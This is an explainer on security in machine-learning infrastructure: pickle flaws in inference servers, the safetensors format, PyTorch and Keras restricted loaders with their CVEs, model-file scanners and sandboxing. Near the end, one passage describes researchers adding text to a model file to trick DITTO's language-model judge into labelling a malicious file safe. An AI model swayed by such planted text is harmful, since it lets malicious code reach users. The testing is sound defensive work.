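Dong and colleagues tried the tool on 20 projects, starting from eight known flaws. They compared it with the general coding agent Claude Code and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the results of a conventional code scanner. They labelled 69 of the candidate flaws as real.

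| Tool | Real flaws found | False reports | Real flaws missed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFRASCOPE | 24 | 7 | 45 | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 | 15 million |

INFRASCOPE's main advantage is that maintainers would waste less time on false reports. It still missed about two thirds of the real flaws, mainly because it looks for close equivalents of the known flaw, while the other two tools searched for flaws of the same general type. The researchers also limited it to three rounds of inspection per project. In the project with the most misses, it found the relevant flaws after eight rounds, at about three times the cost. Several false reports concerned features that are supposed to run code, such as a notebook. Whether such a feature is a vulnerability is a matter of judgement, as it was in the disagreement between Anyscale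 and its critics over Ray.

The researchers found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including those from a separate study of the agent program OpenClaw. By the time of the paper, developers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVE identifiers. None of the eight starting flaws involved a message socket, so the test does not show how well INFRASCOPE would find more cases like ShadowMQ. The starting flaw closest to ShadowMQ was LLaMA-Factory's unsafe loading of adapters, and the tool used it to find 12 similar flaws in three other projects.

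### Replacing pickle with fixed message types

The most direct fix is to define in advance which fields and types each message may contain. The receiver rejects anything else, so a message can no longer specify a function for it to run. Llama Stack, Max Server and LMCache all did this. LMCache has since replaced ZeroMQ as its default with gRPC, a system in which developers define every request and reply.

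This repair requires no keys, but it makes work mainly for developers, and for operators during upgrades. A developer who adds an operation to LMCache has to write its definitions as well as its code. Operators have to upgrade both ends of a connection together, because new versions of LMCache reject cache data in the old format. Clients from version 0.5.7 or earlier also cannot detect that a server has switched to gRPC, so they wait for a reply until they time out.

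The safer format does not have to slow the cluster down. LMCache normally moves cache entries between processes on the same machine through shared memory, but some setups must send them as messages. In the earlier version of this fallback, which LMCache (2026) described in a June blog post, the sender pickled the entries and the server unpickled them. The current version uses fixed types instead. LMCache's *Deployment Guide* warns that the fallback can take seconds for a long prompt, while shared memory takes milliseconds. Most of that delay probably comes from copying the data through the message channel, which the pickled version did too. Shared memory needs access checks of its own, as flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server have shown.

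Fixed types do not establish who sent a message, so anyone who can connect to an open cache server can still send it valid commands, such as one to clear the cache. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user reported that LMCache let strangers read other customers' cached data. LMCache's maintainers had not confirmed the report when The Hacker News covered it, but removing pickle would not prevent such an attack. LMCache offers API key authentication, which is off unless the operator sets a key.

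### Private addresses and shared keys

Binding a socket to the loopback address does not slow communication and requires no keys. But a cluster of several machines needs an address on a private network instead, which lets every program on that network connect.

The setting also has to work as the operator expects. In the vLLM flaw where a PyTorch component listened on every interface, PyTorch's maintainers decided the behaviour was intentional, according to OSV's record. vLLM's developers had to add a workaround that forces the component to use the private address, and developers of other programs that use the component have to do the same.

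NVIDIA added a different check, called an HMAC, to TensorRT-LLM. The sender combines the message with a secret key to compute a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. The receiver must check the tag before it unpickles anything. Computing a tag takes little time for a short command and more for gigabytes of cache entries. Every machine also needs the key, which creates the same distribution problem as Ray's token. If the receiver still uses pickle, an attacker who takes over one machine and finds the key can run code on the others.

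MemKV, a cache store made by the storage company MinIO, limits the overhead of protecting connections by authenticating only each message's control header and timestamp. It will not start without a key, and the authentication tag stops anyone without the key from issuing commands. The tag does not hide the cached data or reveal whether someone has changed it in transit, so MinIO tells operators to use ordinary network connections only on trusted networks.

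### Mutual TLS and network policies

TLS is the protocol that encrypts connections to secure websites. Normally only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both sides do. Each process holds a private key and a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority vouches for the matching public key. When two processes connect, each checks the other's certificate and verifies that the other holds the private key. They then agree on temporary keys and encrypt everything they send. An attacker without a certificate cannot establish a connection over which to send a malicious pickle.

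Mutual TLS adds time to setting up a connection, which matters little if the connection stays open for hours. Encrypting large amounts of data adds more overhead. A processor core can encrypt a few gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit network link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so encrypting at full speed would occupy several cores. Some clusters also let network cards read GPU memory directly, which bypasses the software that normally performs TLS. Mutual TLS is therefore easier to use for commands than for tensors and cache entries, which often travel over a separate, isolated network.

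Certificates also create administrative work, because someone has to issue one to every process and renew it before it expires, or the processes will stop accepting each other's connections. Red Hat automates this for Ray in OpenShift AI 3.0, using a program called cert-manager to create and manage the certificates. This is part of what Red Hat calls the controlled network environment, which requires mutual TLS for all communication inside the cluster. Red Hat's description of the system includes no figures for the effect on speed.

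The platform also applies a network policy, a rule about which containers may connect to which others. The KubeRay add-on creates the policy automatically and allows traffic only within the Ray cluster, so other containers on the same network cannot reach the cluster's ports, even if a developer has left one open by mistake. The policy needs no keys and should have little effect on speed, because the network checks where a connection comes from and not what it carries. It does not stop an attacker who has taken over one of the cluster's machines from reaching the others, because that machine is in the permitted group and holds a valid certificate.

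Operators who write their own policies need to know every port that the software uses. For example, according to LMCache's *Configuration Reference*, LMCache servers that share cache entries with each other open a second port for control messages, and the operating system picks its number by default. The operator has to set a fixed number and allow it in the policy, or the servers cannot share their caches. Kubernetes also accepts policies that its networking software does not support, and these have no effect, so operators should test that a forbidden connection fails.

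## Model file formats that cannot carry code

Pickle is as dangerous in a model file as in a message between servers, and the fix is similar. Developers can store the weights in a format that cannot specify a function, so loading a file never runs instructions from it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such formats data-based, as opposed to code-based formats like pickle. The best-known data-based format for weights is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022.

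### How a safetensors file works

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* defines a safetensors file as having three parts. The first eight bytes are a whole number that gives the length of the header. The second part is the header, which is JSON text of at most 100 MB. It lists each tensor's name, number type and shape (its size along each dimension), plus two offsets that mark where the tensor's data begins and ends. The offsets count from the start of the data section, not the start of the file. The header can also contain notes in an entry called `__metadata__`, but only as text strings. The rest of the file is the data section, which holds the raw numbers.

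Suppose a tiny model has two tensors, a bias of two numbers and a two-by-two grid of weights. Each number takes up four bytes, a type called F32. The header is 118 characters long:

```
{"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]},"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[8,24]}}
```

The library pads the header with spaces to a multiple of eight bytes, so the whole file is 152 bytes long.

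| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 120, the length of the padded header |
| 8–125 | The header text |
| 126–127 | Two spaces |
| 128–135 | The two numbers in the bias |
| 136–151 | The four numbers in the weight grid |

Real headers are longer but have the same structure. A tutorial on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, shows one that is 30,368 bytes long. Its first tensor has 49,152 rows and 576 columns of four-byte numbers, or 113,246,208 bytes in total, so its offsets are 0 and 113,246,208.

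A program that reads the file cannot trust any of these values, because an attacker may have written them. The library's own reader, whose source code is *safetensors/tensor.rs* on docs.rs, rejects a file that fails any of these checks:

1. The file is at least eight bytes long, and the stated header length is no more than 100 million bytes.
2. The whole header fits inside the file.
3. The header is valid text and valid JSON, with the expected fields.
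4. The first tensor starts at offset 0, and each later tensor starts exactly where the previous one ends.
5. Each tensor's shape and type match its offsets. The weight grid needs 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes, and its offsets span 24 − 8 = 16. The reader also rejects shapes whose product is too large for the computer to represent.
6. The last tensor ends exactly at the end of the file. In the example, 8 + 120 + 24 = 152.

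The specification also requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the developers have commented out that check. This reader would therefore accept a header that starts with a space, which a stricter reader would reject.

Once a file has passed the checks, the program reads the numbers at each position and attaches the name, type and shape. The type must come from a fixed list, and everything else in the header is a whole number or text. If an attacker names a tensor after a dangerous function, the program stores the name as text and does not call the function.

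To run code, an attacker would need a bug in the reader, such as a memory error. The library reduces that risk by being small and using Rust. Hugging Face put it at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format familiar to TensorFlow users. However, Hugging Face calls its comparison of formats "probably biased".

Safetensors also loads quickly, which gives developers a reason to adopt it even if they do not care about security. A program can map the file into memory and read only the tensors it needs. According to Hugging Face, this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large open language model, onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

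### The 2023 audit

Some of these checks exist because of an audit. In March 2023, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI had two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits review the library for a week. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, none of high severity.

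The most notable problem was that the reader ignored any extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a second file to create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program would load the harmless safetensors model, while another would load the same file as a malicious Keras model. To demonstrate this, the auditors published their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four such files. The reader also multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow, so extremely large dimensions could produce a plausible size and crash the program later.

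EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution. That was true of the reader, but the script that converted PyTorch files to safetensors opened the original with an unrestricted torch.load, so a malicious pickle could run code on the machine doing the conversion. The auditors did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, and left the severity undetermined. The developers added a warning and a confirmation prompt. Anyone who converts an untrusted file still has to open the pickle once, preferably in a sandbox.

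The developers resolved nine of the ten problems. They had to reverse their fix for the tenth, a ban on empty tensors, because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. They also kept JSON, although the auditors had recommended replacing it in a later version. JSON parsers differ in how they handle repeated names, so two programs could load different tensors from the same file. The specification now forbids repeated names but notes that some parsers may accept them.

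A safetensors file can obey the rule against extra data and still be a polyglot. ZIP programs look for an archive's index near the end of a file, so an attacker could declare a final tensor whose bytes form a ZIP archive. The auditors also suggested starting each file with a fixed signature and a version number, which would make files easier to identify, but safetensors files still begin with the header length.

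### What the format leaves out

To run a model, a program needs the weights, the architecture (the sequence of calculations that uses the weights) and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models, keeps these in separate files. TheCoatlessProfessor's *Transformers Cheatsheet* explains that saving a model writes its configuration, safetensors weights and tokenizer files together. When someone loads the model, the library reads the configuration and selects the matching architecture from its own code.

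Some models are too new or unusual for Transformers to include. Their publishers can put the architecture in the repository as Python files, which the library will run only if the user sets trust_remote_code=True. It then downloads the files and runs them with the user's permissions. Code in the repository can therefore take over the machine even if the weights are safe. Model pages often include the setting in their sample code, so people may copy it without realising what it permits.

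Users who need such a model can read the Python files first, pin the repository to an exact version so that the publisher's later changes don't reach them, and run the model in a sandbox. A better solution is for the library's developers to add the architecture to the library themselves. They did this for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. According to a list of breaking changes on depscope.dev, LightGlue users now have to remove trust_remote_code=True from their scripts.

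The risk in template files is less obvious. A chat template arranges a conversation into the text format a model expects. Publishers usually write it in Jinja, a language with loops and conditions, so a template is a small program. Transformers runs it in Jinja's restricted mode, which blocks access to dangerous Python features, but other software has to take the same precaution.

Safe loading also does little to establish a model's quality or origin. The loader does not check the weights for invalid numbers, and it cannot detect whether someone has trained the model to misbehave. Verifying who published a file requires a signature.

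### GGUF and ONNX

GGUF, introduced in August 2023, is the usual format for llama.cpp and Ollama. It starts with the kind of signature and version number that the Trail of Bits auditors wanted for safetensors. Its metadata can include the architecture's name and settings, the tokenizer and a chat template, so one file is often enough to run a model. The code that implements the architecture is in llama.cpp rather than in the file.

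A GGUF file can include a chat template written in Jinja, which creates a risk that safetensors avoids. In 2024, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a Python package built on llama.cpp, ran these templates without Jinja's sandbox (CVE-2024-34359). A malicious file could use its template to run code, even though the GGUF format itself has no instruction for running code.

ONNX stores a model's architecture as well as its weights, representing the architecture as a graph of standard operations such as multiplication. This lets different programs run the same model without its original Python code. Each program carries out only operations it already implements, and any custom operation needs a separate library that the user must install.

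Researchers disagree about how to classify ONNX. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian et al., 2025) lists it among the formats that let attackers inject code. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) say only that attackers could abuse some ONNX operations in specific settings, and they know of no real attacks. The second description fits the design better, because an ONNX file cannot name an arbitrary Python function the way a pickle can.

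ONNX also uses Protocol Buffers, a data format limited to two gigabytes per file, so large models keep their weights in separate files. The onnx-safetensors library can store those weights as safetensors.

| Format | Contents | Source of the architecture's code | Can the format make the loader run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object | Installed libraries or the file | Yes |
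| Safetensors | Tensors and text notes | Installed library, or Python files if the user permits them | No |
| GGUF | Tensors, settings, tokenizer and template | Installed program | No, but the template needs a sandbox |
| ONNX | Tensors and a graph of operations | Installed program that runs the graph | No, but the graph determines which operations run |

### From Hugging Face project to common standard

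On 8 April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch, vLLM and Ray. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the trademark, code repository and governance now belong to the Linux Foundation, the PyTorch Foundation's parent. The move did not change the file format. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work, but outsiders now have a documented way to become maintainers.

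In The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), the project's leaders describe joining the foundation as a step towards a safe format "everywhere by default". PyTorch has not yet made such a format its default. Hugging Face said in April that it was working with PyTorch's developers so that safetensors "may be used" in the framework's core. A month later, PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) still gave pickle as the default for both torch.save and torch.load. PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.15 on 28 October, and its main changes concern speed, hardware support and training across many GPUs. In *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, Simpson (2026) expects version 2.16 before the end of the year.

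PyTorch's developers cannot simply replace pickle with safetensors, because people use torch.save for nested lists, dictionaries and other Python objects as well as tensors. A saved training run often includes settings and progress counters, which safetensors could store only as text. For now, torch.load uses a restricted mode to make pickle safer.

Transformers has moved faster because it mostly saves models. Version 5, released in January 2026, always saves weights as safetensors. Version 4 users could choose pickle by turning off the safe_serialization option, which version 5 removed. *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026) describes how the removal broke the export function in LLaMA-Factory, which still tried to set the option. Version 5 also splits large models into files of up to 50 GB instead of 5 GB, according to the release notes, *Transformers v5*.

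Version 5 can still load old pickle weights, but it prefers safetensors when a repository has both. Users who want to rule out pickle can set use_safetensors=True, which makes loading fail if there is no safetensors file.

### How many models still use pickle

Two studies of Hugging Face give very different figures for the use of pickle in popular repositories.

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
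|---|---|---|
| Repositories | At least 1,000 downloads a month, any age | More than 1,000 downloads a month, created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Number examined | 16,661, in March 2025 | 10,023 |
| How they identified pickle | File extensions | Hugging Face's scan results, with further tests where these were missing |
| Share containing pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% (929 repositories) |

The two studies sampled different sets of models, so their figures don't show that pickle use fell by four fifths in about a year. Kellas and colleagues measured all the models that were popular at one moment, including some from before safetensors existed. Qin and colleagues measured only new repositories, whose publishers could use safetensors from the start. Their study would exclude an old model with a pickle file even if many people still download it.

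The methods also differ, but this probably explains little of the gap. File extensions can be misleading because several formats may share one. But of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected were pickle based on their extensions, only 580 were not.

The lower figure is good evidence that most publishers of popular new models now avoid pickle. The share of all popular models that use pickle in 2026 is probably higher, because the old repositories are still online. Neither study covers the many repositories with fewer than 1,000 downloads a month.

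Many repositories contain both formats because converting a model adds a file without removing the old one. Hugging Face's conversion tool creates a safetensors copy and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change for the repository's owner to review. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these pull requests and found that most owners ignored them, so pickle remains the only format on those repositories' main pages. Owners who accept often keep the pickle file because older scripts and software versions load it by name.

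A repository with both formats is safe for someone whose software chooses safetensors, but an older program may still load the pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats received 1.7 billion downloads a month, but the count covers whole repositories, so it does not show how often users loaded the pickle. Pickle-only repositories are a clearer concern because their users have no safetensors copy to choose. These repositories received more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most popular models.

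## Restricted loaders, safe modes and scanners for files that can carry code

If a model exists only as a pickle file, loading it requires running some of the file's instructions. A restricted loader lets those instructions use only listed classes and functions. A scanner examines the file beforehand and reports anything suspicious. Keras, a framework for building neural networks, has its own file format and a "safe mode" that is supposed to keep code in a model file from running.

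### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter built into Python. The interpreter keeps its values on a stack, a pile in which each instruction adds or removes items at the top. A file that stores one grid of weights might contain instructions to:

1. Import the function that rebuilds a tensor, and put it on the stack.
2. Add the function's arguments, such as the grid's shape and the location of its numbers.
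3. Take the function and arguments off the stack, call the function, and put the finished tensor there instead.
4. Store the tensor in a dictionary under the name "weight".
5. Stop, and return the dictionary to the program that opened the file.

A malicious file can have the same structure, but it imports a function that runs operating system commands and passes it the attacker's command. The format doesn't mark which functions belong in a model, so the interpreter handles both files the same way.

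Qin and colleagues sort the dangerous instructions into those that import, call and alter objects. A file normally alters only objects it has just built, but it can also import an object that belongs to Python itself and alter that, which affects whatever runs next.

The functions that a legitimate file needs depend on the library that saved it. When Python pickles an object, it calls the object's `__reduce__` method, which the library's developers can write, and records the function and arguments that the method returns. Two libraries can therefore need very different functions, so it is hard to write one list that suits both.

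### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's restricted loader is torch.load's weights_only mode, which replaces Python's pickle interpreter with one that imports nothing. When a file refers to a function or class, the loader looks up the name in a short list of items needed to rebuild tensors and simple containers, and stops with an error if the name is missing.

PyTorch's developers introduced the mode as an option in version 1.13, in 2022. They began warning users in version 2.4 that it would become the default, and made the change in 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki illustrated the danger with a recent attack in which an intern at ByteDance disrupted the training of large models by putting malicious code in checkpoints, the files that store a model's state during training.

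The change had little effect on people who followed PyTorch's advice to save only a state dictionary, which matches each tensor to its name. It broke three other common uses:

- **Whole models.** Some people save the model object itself, including its structure. These files no longer load unless the user sets weights_only=False, which brings back ordinary pickle and all its risks.
- **Arrays from NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work.** The user has to add the missing functions to the list with a tool called safe_globals. The error message explains how.
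- **Custom kinds of tensor.** These need the same additions.

Extending the list is safer than turning the mode off, but Kellas and colleagues point out that users must decide for themselves which functions are harmless. Someone who copies each name from the error message into the list until the file loads gains very little protection.

Kellas and colleagues also measured how often the default list is too short. They took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files and could trace the contents of 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4 per cent), at least one model needed a function or class outside the list. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Only 36 missing functions and classes caused all the rejections, and many were from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

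When the mode rejects a file, library developers often respond by switching the mode off for all their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, did this because its models use functions that are not on PyTorch's list of allowed functions. A person who loads a model through Flair never sees the torch.load setting and may assume that PyTorch's default still applies. In February 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported one of Flair's loading functions as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-3071. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) lists it among related findings.

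### Two failures of the loader

The loader itself has also had serious flaws. According to OSV's entry for CVE-2025-32434, a malicious file could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only=True`. Users of those versions had to turn the mode on themselves, so the flaw defeated a protection they had deliberately chosen. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and made the mode the default.

CVE-2026-24747, the memory flaw in PyTorch's loader, did affect the default setting until version 2.10 fixed it in January 2026. According to OSV, the loader lacked two checks. It didn't check that the pickle instruction for storing a value in a dictionary was applied only to dictionaries, and applying it to other kinds of object could corrupt memory. It also didn't check that the number of elements a file declared matched the data it contained. The list of permitted functions didn't prevent an attack,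 because an attacker could exploit the flaw without calling a forbidden function.

Fixes reach users slowly. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in trixie, a stable release, as vulnerable, although Debian's development version has the fix. Users of that package have the safer default, but it contains a known flaw. Debian's security team classed the flaw as minor and issued no separate advisory, despite its high severity score.

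### Deriving the list from a library's own code

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, writes a separate list for each library. The reasoning behind it is that a library's source code already shows which objects its models contain, so a program can work out what a legitimate file needs before anyone opens one. PickleBall starts from the class of model that the user expects to load and places it in a queue. It then repeats the following steps until the queue is empty:

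1. Take a class from the queue and check whether it has its own `__reduce__` method.
2. If it does, permit files to import and call the function that the method returns, and add the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
3. If it does not, permit files to import the class, and add its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.

The result is a list of permitted imports and a much shorter list of permitted calls. For Flair, the import list has 1,186 entries and the call list has 62.

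This analysis is imperfect because a Python program can attach new attributes to an object at any time. To compensate, when a file contains an import that isn't on the list, PickleBall's loader substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Many of the unexpected items are leftover training records that aren't needed to run the model.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Both PickleBall and the weights-only loader blocked all 84.

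| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by weights-only | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| The other 12 libraries | 157 | 157 | 155 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

All of PickleBall's advantage comes from four libraries. For the other libraries, PyTorch's standard list was enough, and PickleBall did slightly worse because two speech models loaded another pickle file while running. The weights-only loader rejected 37.7 per cent of these models, far more than the 15.4 per cent of repositories in the survey, probably because the researchers chose libraries that define their own kinds of model.

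Most of the failures had mundane causes. For example, some YOLO files use a shorter name for a class than the library's current code does. An engineer could fix that without permitting anything dangerous.

Producing the lists took 9 to 30 seconds per library and needs repeating only when the library's code changes. Loading took 2.62 per cent longer on average than with the version of pickle written in Python, so the slowdown would be greater relative to the faster C version that most programs use. The researchers had to edit five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis tool could read them.

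An attacker could still try to combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader, but they do not rule one out.

### Keras's safe mode and its repairs

A .keras file is a ZIP archive in which a JSON file describes the model's layers. Keras supports Lambda layers, which wrap any Python function, and it can store the function's compiled code in the archive. After researchers showed that attackers could use this to run code, Keras's developers added safe_mode in version 2.13 and turned it on by default. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) explains that the new mode blocked only code embedded in the file, so a file could still name a function already on the user's computer.

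This led to CVE-2025-1550. The JSON file could name any Python function and supply its arguments, and Keras would call the function while loading the model, according to CIRCL's *ghsa-48g7-3x6r-xfhp* (2025). Version 3.9, released in March 2025, only let the file name functions from Keras's own packages.

Those packages also contained dangerous functions, including one that downloads a file from any web address to any folder. According to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-8747, an attacker could use this function to overwrite the file that controls who may log in to the machine. The entry's suggested fixes included checking every function in the approved packages and letting users refuse all Lambda layers.

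Another function in the approved packages turns safe mode off. NVD's *CVE-2025-9906 Detail* describes a model file that called this function first and then loaded a Lambda layer with embedded code. Version 3.11.0 fixed both flaws. According to GCVE's *GHSA-36fq-jgmw-4r9c* (2025), Keras now applies safe mode before it reads any settings from the file, so the file can no longer turn safe mode off while it is being loaded.

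The remaining gaps were mostly in features that load a second format inside or alongside the new one. Keras still accepted older HDF5 files but ignored safe_mode=True when loading them. Its documentation said that the setting applied only to the newer format, but OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* argues that the lack of a warning gave users a false sense of security. In Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, a layer that wraps a PyTorch model could also run code despite safe mode, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-49655 Detail*.

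In April 2026 a similar problem appeared in a layer that wraps models saved in TensorFlow's own format, SavedModel. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) records that Keras 3.13.0 would load such a model from a location an attacker chose, and the attacker's code would run when the victim used the model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1462* page lists no workaround that meets the company's standards.

A mistake in the setting's logic followed three months later. Safe mode can be on, off or unset, and OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) shows that version 3.14.0 treated "unset" as "off" when a program rebuilt a Lambda layer directly instead of through the usual loading function. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists 3.15.0 as the first version without this flaw. But in 3.15.0 the PyTorch wrapper still opened pickle data without restrictions when safe mode was unset, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12484*.

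The repairs were repeatedly incomplete because Keras's loader does much more than PyTorch's. It has to turn names in a file into working Python objects, including custom layers and models in other formats, each with its own loading code. A developer who adds a layer has to remember safe mode, and an attacker needs only one omission. The first repair was also too coarse because it approved whole packages, while PyTorch's list approves individual functions and leaves the model's structure to code that the user already has.

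Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that the range of things a file can describe matters more than whether it is written in JSON or pickle. The researchers, from the Politecnico di Milano, had reported several of the Keras flaws. When they reported the HDF5 problem, Google's security team declined to fix it and said that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers did fix it, in version 3.11.3.

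The same researchers found three flaws in Skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a popular toolkit for simpler kinds of machine learning. Skops lists the unfamiliar types in a file and asks the user to approve them before loading it. In two of the flaws, the loader checked one part of the file's description and then acted on another, so a user could approve a harmless integer type and get something different. The third flaw was in a feature that creates documentation for a model. If the file was not a ZIP archive, the feature switched to a pickle-based loader without telling the user. Skops's developers fixed all three flaws, and the feature now needs explicit permission to use pickle.

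New versions protect only people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer 3.x releases.

### How much users trust these settings

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Each participant saw short Python scripts and rated how comfortable they would be running them, on a scale from 1 to 10. The participants did not know the study was about security.

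| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe_mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch weights_only | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Some increase in comfort is reasonable, because both settings block the simplest attacks. But people trusted Keras's setting more than PyTorch's, although Keras's has failed more often. The name may be part of the reason, since "safe" implies more protection than the descriptive "weights only". The researchers also suggest that participants may have seen an extra risk in the PyTorch script because it required users to obtain the model's code separately. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the figures are only a rough guide to what practitioners think.

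Of the 53 participants, 39 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs in the study that documented any scanning. PyTorch Hub runs Python code from other people's GitHub repositories without checking it.

### Scanners and false alarms

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attack files to test the hub's four scanners. The flaws had been public for several weeks. One scanner recognised the attack behind CVE-2025-1550, and Hugging Face labelled the file "Unsafe" because it displays the most severe verdict. It labelled the two attacks on Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. It also labelled a Keras model "Unsafe" that had a Lambda layer that did nothing.

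Most pickle scanners compare the functions in a file with lists of safe or dangerous names, which can lead them to miss malicious models or flag harmless ones. A list of dangerous names always has gaps. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, the scanner ModelScan missed nine of 84 malicious models, five of them because they used functions that weren't on its list. Harmless models may also need functions that attackers can misuse. For example, YOLO models reconnect their own components with getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous.

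Qin and colleagues measured false alarms on 706 harmless pickle files from popular repositories. PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of them, or 25.1 per cent. The sample wasn't typical, because it consisted of files without a valid scan result on Hugging Face and 21 that the hub had labelled "unsafe". Those 21 were the only files with that label among 8,859 scan results, and the researchers found nothing malicious in any of them.

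Their own scanner, DITTO, examines how a file uses each function. It lets the machine learning framework find the pickle data, because scanners that search for it themselves can miss data in unusual packaging. DITTO then simulates the pickle interpreter. It performs routine steps, but records suspicious imports, calls and alterations without executing them. It also records the steps that led to them. A language model then uses this record to classify the file as either rebuilding a model or doing something else.

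In October 2026 the researchers reported a comparison on PickleBench, their collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table exclude files that a scanner could not process.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
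| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, flags nearly everything because its default list permits only a few of Python's built-in types. ModelScan has a low rate of false alarms, but this is less impressive because it failed to scan a fifth of the files.

False alarms matter so much because malicious files are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 files are malicious and that a scanner catches all 10. At PickleScan's false-alarm rate in the first test, 25.1 per cent, it would also flag about 2,507 of the 9,990 harmless files. At DITTO's rate of 0.7 per cent, it would flag about 70. A reviewer would find one malicious file in roughly every 250 alerts at PickleScan's rate and one in every eight at DITTO's. Few people would read carefully through hundreds of false alerts, so at the higher rate malicious files could get through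 in practice even though the scanner had flagged them all.

DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model used for the final judgement. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO raised three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. In 7 of DeepSeek's 20 false alarms over three runs, the output gave reasons why the file was harmless but still classified it as malicious.

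An attacker could also add text to a model file to make the language model classify the file as safe. Qin and colleagues tried this with a simple note that described the malicious step as a standard part of PyTorch, and DITTO still caught the attack. They acknowledge that a message tailored to a particular language model might succeed. A clean report is therefore not enough reason to open an untrusted pickle file outside a sandbox.

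## How containers, gVisor and microVMs isolate a workload

If a scanner misses a malicious pickle file, the file's code runs with all the access of the process that loads it. A sandbox reduces that access. The three common kinds are ordinary containers, gVisor and microVMs, and they differ mainly in which kernel handles a program's system calls. Opening a file shows the difference well because nearly every program does it and it requires a system call.

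### Opening a file in an ordinary container

Suppose a program in a container opens `/data/model.bin`. The processor switches to the host's kernel, which then does the following:

1. It checks the system call against the container's filter, a Linux feature called seccomp.
2. It looks up the path among the container's own files, so `/data` can be a different folder from `/data` on the host.
3. It checks whether the program has permission to read the file.
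4. It opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for later reads.

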